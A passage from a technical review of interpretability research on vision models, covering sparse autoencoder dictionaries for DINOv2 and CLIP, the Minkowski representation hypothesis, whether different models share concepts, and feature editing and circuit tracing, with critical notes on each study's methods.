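The full linear representation hypothesis requires that there are more atoms than dimensions, that the weights are sparse and that the atoms are nearly perpendicular. This dictionary can't be used to test whether there are more atoms than dimensions, because the researchers chose its size of 32,000 atoms. It mostly meets the sparsity requirement, since 8 atoms reconstruct a token well, although the position latents are an exception.

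The evidence is weakest for near-orthogonality. A computer search for the most spread-out arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions found one where the largest overlap between any two directions was 0.066. The real dictionary is less spread out than this arrangement, and even than random directions. Many atoms form tight clusters, and the dictionary as a whole is concentrated in relatively few dimensions. Atoms that are often active together are only slightly more likely to point the same way (correlation 0.28), and Fel and colleagues note that linear reconstruction may produce some positive correlation by itself.

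Some of these departures could come from the SAE rather than from DINOv2. The clearest case is the pairs of opposite atoms, such as left and right or white shirts and black shirts. The weaker linear hypothesis allows a linear axis with a positive and a negative end, but a non-negative code needs two opposite atoms to cover it. Absorption can also produce overlap, because a "Dalmatian" atom halfway between the "dog" and "spotted" directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Splitting also produces overlap when several atoms cover slightly different kinds of bridge.

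A hierarchy in the network could also explain the clusters. The directions for dog breeds, for example, might overlap because they share a direction for "dog", while remaining nearly perpendicular to those for unrelated concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposed MP-SAE for structures of this kind. It shares several authors with the DINOv2 dictionary paper, so the two are not independent, but they suggest different changes to the linear hypothesis. *From Flat to Hierarchical* keeps directions and lets related ones overlap, while the DINOv2 paper replaces directions with regions.

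### A token as a sum of mixtures

Fel and colleagues call their alternative the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It says that a network has groups of landmarks, which they call archetypes, and that a token takes a mixture from each of a few groups and adds the mixtures together. In a mixture, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. One group might contain animals and another colours:

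token = (0.8 rabbit + 0.2 cat) + (0.75 brown + 0.25 white)

This token is mostly rabbit among the animals and mostly brown among the colours. To draw it in two dimensions, let rabbit = (3, 0), cat = (1, 0), brown = (0, 3) and white = (0, 1). The animal mixture is (2.6, 0), the colour mixture is (0, 2.5), and the token is their sum, (2.6, 2.5). The mixtures of the two animals form a line segment, as do the mixtures of the two colours. Adding each point of one segment to each point of the other fills a square with corners at (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), which is called the Minkowski sum of the two segments.

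Under the linear hypothesis, a token can have any amount of the rabbit concept, so moving from (3, 3) to (6, 3) adds more rabbit without changing the amount of cat. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, (3, 3) is already a pure rabbit in pure brown, and the network never produces (6, 3). Moving towards rabbit also always means moving away from cat. A concept is then a landmark or the region around it, and is naturally measured by how close a token is to the landmark.

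The proposal has a precedent in the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors' theory of conceptual spaces, in which concepts are convex regions, so anything between two members of a category is also a member. Fel and colleagues also point to DINOv2's training, which compares images and patches with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes. This may encourage the network to describe each token in terms of reference points. However, the tokens pass through an additional small network before the comparison, so they need not have this form themselves.

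### Where attention comes in

The main theoretical argument comes from how attention works. An attention head computes a vector, called a value, for each token in the image. To update one token, it takes a weighted average of all the values, using positive weights that add up to 1. If a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two values, its output lies on the line segment between them. With more values, the output lies inside the shape they enclose.

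An attention layer has several heads, 12 in this version of DINOv2. Each head produces a mixture of values. A linear map transforms these values without changing their proportions in the mixture, and the layer adds the results from all the heads. The output of attention is therefore a sum of mixtures, one per head. Fel and colleagues prove this result, which holds for every standard transformer.

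The proven result is considerably weaker than the hypothesis. The values in the proof are computed from each image, so they differ between images, while the hypothesis requires landmarks such as "rabbit" that stay the same across images. All 12 heads contribute to every token, but the hypothesis requires that only a few groups are active at a time. The proof also covers only a single attention step. It leaves out the addition of the attention output to the token's existing vector and the nonlinear network that then changes the result. Attention can easily produce sums of mixtures, but that doesn't guarantee that the mixtures are of concepts.

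### How strong is the evidence?

Fel and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary and compatible with other explanations. When they reduced each image's tokens to three dimensions and displayed these as red, green and blue, the colours changed smoothly across the picture and followed the outlines of objects. A few dimensions accounted for most of the variation among an image's tokens. The pattern remained after they removed the directions that encode position, so position doesn't explain it. But neighbouring patches usually look alike, and any network that gives similar patches similar tokens would produce smooth maps.

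They also compared two kinds of path between tokens. A straight line soon moved far from any real token, while a path that went from each token to a near neighbour stayed close to the data. The second result is almost guaranteed, because each step is short and joins two real tokens. The first is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, like the square above, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The finding fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups, which the hypothesis allows. In that case, the linear hypothesis predicts the same thing, because the midpoint of two sparse sums usually has more active atoms than either.

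In another test, they described every token of an image as a mixture of landmarks from a single group. Ten landmarks per image gave a smaller reconstruction error than their SAE, even though mixtures are much more tightly constrained than sparse sums. But they fitted the ten landmarks to a single image with 261 tokens, whereas the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images. Since a few dimensions already capture most of an image's variation, ten vectors chosen for that image should do well under many different rules for combining them. Comparing the landmarks with ten ordinary PCA or NMF atoms per image would show whether mixtures have any special advantage.

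Finally, the landmarks fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. The SAE's own latents showed no such groups. The SAE may obscure them, or they may come from the method that imposed mixtures.

The dictionary also influences the results. It is an archetypal SAE, so every atom has to be a weighted average of real activations, here represented by 128,000 cluster centres. This constraint makes the atoms resemble landmarks, though it doesn't force the tokens to be mixtures, because the weights on the atoms don't have to add up to 1. It probably also affects the angles between atoms. Averages of activations inherit whatever the activations have in common, so they start out closer together than the random directions that Fel and colleagues compared them with. Random points from the permitted region, or an ordinary TopK SAE trained on the same tokens, would have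 been better baselines. The constraint can't explain everything, since atoms that all shared a large common component could not point in opposite directions. It also doesn't affect the experiments with smooth maps, paths and position, which used the tokens directly.

Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2025 that every SAE design builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts and tends to miss concepts that violate them. For example, if black and white are at opposite ends of an axis, grey is in the middle, so no direction along that axis gives grey patches a higher score than both black and white ones. A latent that thresholds a dot product can't pick out grey on that axis, but a measure of distance from a grey reference point could. An SAE built to find directions will find them whether or not the network is organised around them, and the same caution applies to methods built to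 find mixtures.

Some concepts may be represented by neither a single direction nor a convex region. An object's angle returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, so a network might represent it as a closed loop, with nearby angles next to each other. Such a curved set of activations is called a concept manifold. The loop isn't convex, because the midpoint between the points for 0 and 180 degrees is the centre of the loop, which doesn't correspond to any angle. The recurring low-dimensional regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found behind unstable latents may include such manifolds.

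If the Minkowski hypothesis is right, the activations of one layer can't fully reveal the groups. For instance, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, so someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether the network had combined two groups of three landmarks or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which record how the network put the final vector together.

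## Do different vision models learn the same concepts?

Most evidence on how vision models organise concepts comes from studies of one network at a time, and much of it from DINOv2. If models with different training learned the same concepts, researchers would need to interpret those concepts only once.

Comparing the models unit by unit doesn't work. Random starting weights influence which unit responds to what, so unit 12 in one model has no special relation to unit 12 in another. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but divided them among their units differently. A few units, called "Rosetta neurons" in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), do appear across architectures and tasks, but these matches don't show how similar two networks are overall.

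### One number for a whole layer

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes how similar each pair of images is in each model, then measures how well the two sets of similarities match. Because it compares these similarities instead of individual units, rotating a model's activations leaves the score the same, even though every unit changes.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used similarity scores to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve because they converge on a shared representation of the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that simply making a network wider or deeper can raise these scores. They corrected for this by estimating how high the score would be if the images in the two models were paired at random. After the correction, the convergence seen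 with measures like CKA largely disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which images were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two models might both place a husky next to a wolf but disagree about how close they are.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the score also depends on which images the researchers use. Even a well-calibrated score can't show which concepts two models share.

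### Matching one concept at a time

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compare models concept by concept. They use CRAFT to extract ten concepts per class from one model, then fit a regularised linear regression that predicts each image crop's concept weights from the other model's activations. The correlation between predicted and true weights is the concept's similarity score.

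One test of the method used two small networks trained on bird photographs with added pink squares. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a species of duck, so it helped to identify them. For the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it didn't help to identify any of them. The first network had a pink-square concept. The second network scored about zero on that concept but high on two other eider concepts.

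In networks trained on ImageNet, most concepts scored above about 0.6, but some important ones did not. A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision transformer could not reproduce. The regression based on the transformer reacted too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people.

The regression is a kind of probe, so a high score shows only that the concept is decodable from the second model.

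### One dictionary for three models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary for several models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share the same list of latents. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick one model at random and take its activations for a batch of image patches.
2. Use that model's encoder to turn each activation into a code with a few active latents.
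3. Give the code to every model's decoder, which tries to reconstruct its own model's activation for the same patch.
4. Add up the errors and update the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

An encoder can lower the total error only by producing codes that the other decoders can also use. This pushes a given latent, such as latent 500, towards the same meaning in every model.

Thasarathan and colleagues applied this to DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, using 6,144 latents. To find shared latents, they counted how often each latent was active in each model and computed the entropy of the three models' shares of the total, scaled from 0 to 1. A latent scores 1 if it is equally active in all three models, 0.63 if it is equally active in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 latents formed a peak at 1, and a second group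 clustered around 0.6.

This measure ignores which patches activate the latent, so a latent that was active on wheels in one model and equally often on dogs in another would still score 1. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a latent that was active in one model was active in both others on the same patch. For the roughly 100 latents that contributed most to reconstruction, this happened 50–80% of the time. The averages were much lower, at 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the supervised transformer and 27% for DINOv2.

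They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal, because a latent's number of joint activations correlated with its contribution to reconstruction (0.63 overall, and 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 joint activations). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a latent that is active more often has more chances to be jointly active and also tends to have a higher average activation, which determines its contribution. The share of a latent's activations that were joint would have been a fairer measure than the number of joint activations.

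The latents specific to one model are consistent with how that model was trained. Some latents active only in DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views and the top faces of boxes. One SigLIP latent responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star", as one might expect from a model trained on captions.

Only 23% to 38% of the shared dictionary's atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a counterpart in an SAE trained on a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as evidence that joint training finds new concepts. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also differ considerably, so the comparison needs a second single-model SAE as a baseline.

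### How much agreement does the training create?

Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that joint training favours concepts that all the models represent well. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) shows how strong such effects can be. It trains shared dictionaries on a DINO model and on CLIP's image and text encoders. For each latent, it adds up the three encoders' values, then keeps the k latents with the highest totals, so all three encoders must use the same latents. It also trains each model's code to reconstruct the others' activations.

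A latent's meaning in two models was compared by counting the labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each. If one set has 40 cats and 10 dogs and the other has 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is the sum of the smaller counts for each label divided by the sum of the larger counts, (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67.

| How the active latents are chosen | Trained to reconstruct other models? | Average overlap |
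|---|---|---|
| Jointly | Yes | 0.80 |
| Jointly | No | 0.73 |
| Separately | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separately | No | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | Yes | 0.22 |

The models and images were the same in every row, so the difference between 0.17 and 0.80 comes from how the dictionary was trained. Neither figure measures how much the models have in common. With separate selection and no cross-reconstruction, nothing links a latent in one model to the latent with the same number in another, so shared concepts could be present under different numbers. With joint selection, a latent can be active in DINO on an image only if it is selected on the combined total, so much of the overlap comes from the selection method.

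SPARC used its code for CLIP images to predict DINO's activations and explained 56% of their variation. According to SPARC's formulas, however, DINO's own encoder helped choose which latents were active, so the code already contained some information about the activations it was used to predict. The result is therefore weaker evidence of shared concepts than a prediction from CLIP alone would be.

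The universal SAE's low score isn't conclusive either, because the SAE evidently trained poorly on the new combination of models. In this experiment it explained only 11% of the variation in DINO's activations from DINO's own code, compared with 77% for DINOv2 in the original paper.

### What captions and training objectives change

Researchers can train a separate dictionary for each model to avoid building in agreement between them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP and DINOv2 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, with 24,576 latents for each model. One CLIP latent was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 latent they found was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that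 activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP latent was active on car crashes, plane crashes and cartoon crashes, and again they found no reliable counterpart in DINOv2.

Stevens and colleagues attribute these differences to language. The explanation is plausible, since captions use the word "Brazil" for things that look nothing alike, and it fits the latent for "pool" that Grandien and colleagues found in CLIP. But the evidence consists of examples chosen by hand, and CLIP also learned from different images than DINOv2. DINOv2 might represent Brazil with several latents, or have a Brazil latent that another training run of the sparse autoencoder would find. A linear probe for Brazilian scenes could test whether DINOv2 lacks the information or just a single latent for it.

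*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) compares four transformers with the same architecture: CLIP, DINO, a masked autoencoder and a model trained on labels. It defines concepts as clusters of activations, which can have any shape, so it doesn't assume that concepts are directions. Two models agree on a pair of patches if both put the patches in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters. The overall score is a graded version of the share of pairs on which the models agree, and it can be broken down by concept.

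Early layers were more alike across models than late ones. Kondapaneni and colleagues also found the highest similarity in early layers, with a slight rise near the final layer. DINO and the masked autoencoder were more alike than either was to the other two models. The supervised model had the same architecture and also learned from ImageNet, so those two factors alone can't explain the similarity, and the training objective probably matters.

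The scores are hard to interpret. With 100 equally large clusters per model, two unrelated clusterings would agree on 98% of pairs, because both would put most pairs in different clusters. A baseline with shuffled images, like the one Gröger and colleagues use, would show how much of the agreement exceeds chance.

Vielhaben and colleagues also report that the concepts in the supervised model's late layers were the least organised by meaning. The other three models grouped dog-like animals together more clearly. This finding is less certain because they judged it partly by eye and their clustering was less reliable for those layers.

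### Concepts can change layers during training

Comparing the same layer in two models can miss a shared concept if it appears at different depths. A concept's depth can also change within one model during training. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) follows a small 12-layer transformer through 300 epochs, or passes over ImageNet. It trains SAEs with 960 latents on the class token at many combinations of epoch and layer.

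To look for a latent at another epoch or layer, they applied its original SAE there and also searched for the best match in the SAE trained at that point. In both cases they compared the latents' rankings of the images, then kept the higher correlation. They counted a latent as having "migrated" if the average layer where it was detectable shifted by more than one layer during training.

Latents migrated mostly early in training, and usually towards earlier layers. In the layers and epochs where migration was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most 4% of the latents from any epoch and layer moved deeper. The deep layers also stabilised first. One possible explanation is that early layers gradually learn to compute properties that were at first detectable only in deeper layers.

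Latents also became more class-specific during training. In the sample that Järve and colleagues classified, 70 of 825 latents (8%) responded mainly to one class after the first epoch. That share rose to 27% at epoch 100 and 33% at epoch 300, so most of the increase came in the first third of training.

The method can produce a path even for a latent with no good match. It keeps any correlation above half of the latent's best score elsewhere, so if that score is only 0.2, correlations just above 0.1 are kept. A fixed minimum correlation would remove such cases. Järve and colleagues also trained only one network on each of two datasets, and they did not study patch tokens.

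### Borrowing a language model's dictionary

If concepts were shared even between language and vision, a dictionary learned from text could name what a vision model represents. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* with a method called VISTA. They used a common design in which a linear map, the projector, passes patch tokens from a vision encoder to a language model. VISTA trains only the projector, both to help the language model produce the right text and to keep the image tokens easy to reconstruct with SAEs already trained on the language model's text activations. The latents in those SAEs are labelled, so a patch can be named by the labels of the latents active on it.

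For each image and layer, another language model checked whether any of the three most active latents corresponded to something visible in the image. With DINOv2 and the language model Gemma-2-2B, the extra training goal roughly tripled the success rate. Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the patch that most activated an object's latent lay inside the box around that object. It did 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA (a self-supervised model that learns to predict the representations of hidden image regions), and 20% for CLIP. If the boxes covered a fifth of the image on average, random patches would also score 20%.

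Training the projector created much of the match, so these results don't show that vision and language models arrive at the same dictionary by themselves. Without the extra goal, image tokens in Gemma came to resemble text activations only in the last layers, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B they never did. Kravets and colleagues also tried to make the language model stop mentioning an object by subtracting the object's text direction from the relevant patches. On a scale from 0 to 2, this scored 1.43 for DINOv2 with the extra goal and 0.22 without it. The encoder must still supply information about objects that a linear map can pass on, as in probing. The method also can't name a visual concept that has no text latent, which may be a problem for some of DINOv2's perspective cues.

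### Shared images and shared architecture

Two models may also agree because they were trained on similar images or have similar designs. All three models in the universal SAE were vision transformers, and the dictionary was trained only on ImageNet. Thasarathan and colleagues found similar patterns of joint activation when they ran the dictionary on textures and celebrity faces. This shows that the patterns don't depend on ImageNet's test images, but the latents were still learned from its training images.

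Kondapaneni and colleagues varied the training of a ResNet-18 more directly and found that, with the architecture fixed, changing the training images changed which concepts the network learned. Two copies trained on the same bird photographs from different random starting weights had highly similar concepts. A network trained on photographs of both birds and cars had a concept for the racing stripes on a Ford Mustang, which a network trained only on birds could not reproduce.

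A stronger test of universality would use models with different architectures and no training images in common. Researchers would train a separate dictionary for each model, match the concepts afterwards, and compare these matches with those between untrained networks. Concepts that still recurred would be much harder to explain as products of shared data or of the matching method.

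## Does changing a feature change what the model does?

Even if the images that most activate a latent all show blue feathers, later layers may not use the latent, or may use it for something other than colour. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites language-model research in which changing a latent had effects that its activating examples didn't predict.

To find out what a latent does, researchers change its value, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs. Gradient-based scores such as TCAV's only estimate the effect of a tiny change.

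### Editing one latent

The standard edit moves an activation along the latent's atom. If x is a patch token, D is the atom, z is the latent's current value and z′ is the new one, the edited token is

x′ = x + (z′ − z)D

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026) derive this by decoding the SAE's code before and after the change and adding only the difference to the token x. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore stays in x.

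In the earlier two-unit example, the SAE encoded the patch token (1.1, 0.1) as "striped" at strength 1 and reconstructed it as (1, 0). Removing the stripes subtracts (1, 0) and leaves the SAE's error, (0.1, 0.1). If a researcher instead replaced the whole token with the decoder's output for the edited code, the token would become (0, 0), and a change in the network's answer could come from losing either the stripes or the error.

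The choice of z′ determines what the edit tests:

- **Removing** a feature sets z′ to zero or to the latent's average value. If a behaviour disappears, the network needed the latent for it on those images.
- **Strengthening** a feature, also called steering, raises z′. If a behaviour appears, the latent can produce it in that context.
- **Transplanting** a feature gives the latent the value it has on another image. For example, a horse patch could receive the value of "striped" from a zebra patch.

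*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes removing a feature as evidence of necessity and steering it as evidence of sufficiency. These two kinds of evidence can conflict because a network may have several ways to reach the same answer. Gu and colleagues scale a latent, which can't add a concept to a patch where the latent is zero.

### A blue jay without blue feathers

Stevens and colleagues tested edits of this kind in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a revised version of their comparison of CLIP and DINOv2. They trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of CLIP. They also trained a linear classifier, which identified 200 bird species from the final class token with 79.9% accuracy. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing patches and found a latent that seemed to represent blue feathers. When they reduced that latent, the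 prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

Three more edits gave similar results. For example, suppressing "yellow feathers" changed one prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a latent for dark necklace markings changed another from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler. The edits changed patch tokens, but the classifier uses only the class token, so CLIP's last layer must have carried the change from the patch tokens to the class token.

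For segmentation, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier to label each of DINOv2's patch tokens. When they suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch of a beach photograph, the classifier relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels elsewhere stayed much the same. In another photograph, suppressing a "car" latent removed all the cars, but also a van, from the predicted segmentation.

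The edits were meant to change only the chosen concept. The bird classifier outputs only a species, so it doesn't show whether an edit preserved other traits, such as beak shape. The segmentation examples test this more directly, because the labels of other patches are visible. Stevens and colleagues conclude that the latents are functionally independent, but that would follow only if the edit had actually altered the other patches' latents. If suppressing "sand" means setting its latent to zero, patches where it was already zero can change only through attention in the last layer.

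The main control compared the same image before and after the edit, with the network and classifiers frozen. Stevens and colleagues describe the demonstrations as qualitative. They don't report how often such edits succeed or what happens when they change a random latent by the same amount. Changing a random latent might also switch the prediction from blue jay to a closely related species.

A new prediction also doesn't show which property changed, since blue jays and Clark's nutcrackers differ in more than colour. Gu and colleagues therefore used a decoder to reconstruct images from the edited patch tokens. To test whether these images help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a latent and asked which of two similar photographs would activate it more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3.

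| Evidence about the latent | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All three | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The edited pictures helped slightly with birds, where the latents tend to represent finer details, but not with ImageNet. Photographs that barely activate the latent helped more in both cases, and they don't need an image decoder. The test measures only how well the evidence predicts activation, not what the latent does to the network's output.

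### How many latents can steer CLIP?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), the group that released the Prisma SAEs, measured the effects of many edits instead of choosing examples. They set one latent at a time to a fixed value, usually a very high one, on all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes in the words' probabilities, averaged over images. A latent that moves nearly all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

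At layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 latents (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100 shifted almost all of the model's output to one concept. One of them made CLIP output "dragon" regardless of the image. In CLIP's deeper layers, typically 10–15% of latents scored above 0.1.

CLIP's own units were steerable about as often as the SAE's latents, but the SAE has 49,152 latents and the CLIP layer has 768 units. In a sample of a quarter of each, steering the SAE's latents reached about 550 words and steering CLIP's units reached about 50. The SAE's advantage comes from its size, since this is only 4.5 words per 100 latents, compared with 26 per 100 units.

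A latent can score well without having a single meaning or a correct label. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that a latent promoting both "carrot" and "organization" could do so. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the vocabulary may lack the right word or the latent may work only in combination with others. Random directions of the same strength would have been a useful baseline, since a large enough push in any direction might favour a few words.

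They used better controls when they removed latents to correct mistakes. In one task, classifying the gender of celebrities, hair colour can mislead the classifier. They removed latents that were more active on blond people than on others, choosing the cut-off on separate validation images. Under a strict rule, the cut-off had to maximise both overall accuracy and accuracy in the group where CLIP did worst. Accuracy in that group rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at best, while removing random latents left it at 77.8% and removing CLIP's own units never raised it above 78.9%. Under a relaxed rule, which gave priority to the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the best result was 86.7%, compared with 78.9% for random latents and 80.6% for units.

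One image changes a score by 1/180, so the best improvements amount to six images under the strict rule and 16 under the relaxed one. Each was the best result from more than 50 combinations of layer and SAE, although several others came close. On photographs of water and land birds with misleading backgrounds, the same method raised accuracy in the worst group from 22.4% to 24.6% under the strict rule and to 36.6% under the relaxed one.

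Removing latents also improved accuracy on images that contain misleading text, like the apple labelled "iPod". Joseph and colleagues removed 495 latents associated with added text, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79% on three benchmarks, and fell by 0.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images. An existing defence that adds a learned token to the text prompt reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same benchmarks.

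Steering can improve accuracy even if nobody knows what the latents mean. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that steers CLIP's class token without using labels. With a large CLIP model, the method improved accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than with a smaller model. So better accuracy after an edit is not evidence that a latent's label is correct.

### Which concepts change when CLIP is adapted?

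Edits can also help explain how a network learns a new task. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of CLIP and found the latents active on the most patches in each ImageNet class. Turning off these latents sharply reduced accuracy. Turning off the same number of random latents had little effect, as did turning off latents common across the whole dataset. The comparison with common latents is more informative because most random latents are inactive on any given image, so turning them off changes nothing.

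Their experiment also shows why it matters to preserve the SAE's error. Accuracy was 68.3% with CLIP's original activations but 64.8% with the SAE's reconstructions, even with every latent left on. (A footnote suggests that they added the error back, but then this edit would have changed nothing.)

Lim and colleagues then studied MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP by adding learned tokens to the inputs of its image and text encoders without changing its weights. They applied the same SAE before and after adaptation and compared the leading latents for each class. The table shows the average number per class for three of the 11 datasets.

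| Dataset | Prominent before and after | Lost prominence | Gained prominence | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% |
| Textures | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 53.1% → 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 42.6% → 73.1% |

On flower images, accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points while the prominent latents hardly changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The satellite images were the main exception. When the researchers kept only a class's top latents, the adapted model was also more accurate than the original with the same number.

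The method probably understates how much the concepts changed. It counts the patches on which a latent is active and ignores how strongly it is active. It also counts a latent as changed only if it moves from the top 50 to below the top 100, or the reverse. The SAE learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so it has no latents for concepts that only the adapted model represents. MaPLe also changes the text encoder, which computes the class vectors, so some of the new connections may not involve the image encoder. Adaptation that changes the weights could work differently.

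### What causes a latent to activate?

An edit tests what happens after a latent activates. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) ask which parts of the image caused the activation in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. These parts may be far from the patches where the latent is most active, as with DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents.

They trace a latent's activation back through the network to the input patches. One CLIP latent, which they call "Despair", was strongest on a patch of floor, but the tracing pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. To check their method, they started with a blank image and added patches in order of estimated importance. The latent's activation recovered faster than when they started with the patches where it had been most active.

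The researchers also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer of a CLIP model. At layer 22, about 14 were most active away from the part of the image that caused them to activate. In layers before the ninth, this happened only with latents active on the class token. These results help correct a latent's label, but "causal" here refers to the image's effect on the latent. A latent with a clear cause could still have no effect on CLIP's output.

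### From lines to curves

A circuit is a set of features in successive layers and the links through which earlier ones influence later ones. In the best-known early example, published in 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues found channels in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that respond to curves at particular angles, and traced them back to channels that respond to short lines. A convolutional layer has a fixed weight for each pair of channels and each relative position, so the researchers could read from the weights which lines at which positions raise a curve detector's activation.

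Vision transformers are harder to study this way, because attention depends on the image and connects hundreds of tokens. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, simplify the problem by training an SAE at every layer and averaging each latent over all tokens. They then estimate the importance of a link from latent u to a later latent d as

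I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u₀)

Here m is the class score and u₀ is the median value of u across the dataset. Suppose a "wheel" latent has a value of 3 and a median of 0. If each unit of "wheel" raises a "freight car" latent by 0.5, and each unit of "freight car" raises the class score by 2, the link's importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

To build a circuit for an image, the method starts with the most important latents in the last layer. It then works back one layer at a time to the first, keeping the latents with the strongest links to those already chosen. It also corrects the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

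To test a circuit's faithfulness, the researchers replace everything outside it with median values and measure how much of the class score remains. A faithfulness of 0% means the circuit does no better than an empty one, and 100% means it fully recovers the original class score. The table shows averages over different circuit sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Circuit | Class-trained transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
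|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Latents, basic method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Latents, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Units, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The full method clearly finds latents that matter to the class score. However, a circuit can also include the SAE's error in a layer, so some of a high faithfulness score may come from information that no latent explains. Faithfulness also doesn't show that the links between latents are right. To test the links, Kim, Kim and colleagues removed a circuit's latents from one layer and measured how much its later latents weakened. In the class-trained transformer, the average reduction was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. This difference supports the links, but it is much less striking than the evidence that the latents matter to the class score.

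One of their circuits resembles the curve circuit in GoogLeNet. Latents for colour contrast feed a line latent, which feeds a curve latent, and the line and curve latents both feed a more complex curve detector. Another circuit shows how the network recognises a Granny Smith apple. Latents for green dominate the early layers, latents for round shapes appear at layer 6, and one specific to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9.

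The circuit for "freight car" contained latents for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet but doesn't make something a freight car. Kim, Kim and colleagues used one image per class to find such misleading latents in seven classes, then removed them. This made the network better at distinguishing real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature, and the AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that searched all the training images of each class reached an AUC of 0.917.

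These circuits don't show how attention and the small networks inside each layer produce the links. Transcoders fill part of this gap. Each is trained to predict the output of one of those small networks from its input, using a few active latents. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that transcoders suit circuit tracing better than SAEs because they approximate the computation itself. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained versions for CLIP that predict each layer's output from latents in that layer and all earlier ones. These transcoders explained about 85–95% of the variation in the outputs. Keeping only the contributions of the four most important of 12 layers was enough to recover CLIP's accuracy. The transcoders don't model attention, so they can't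 explain links that depend on moving information between patches.

### When an edit gives the wrong answer

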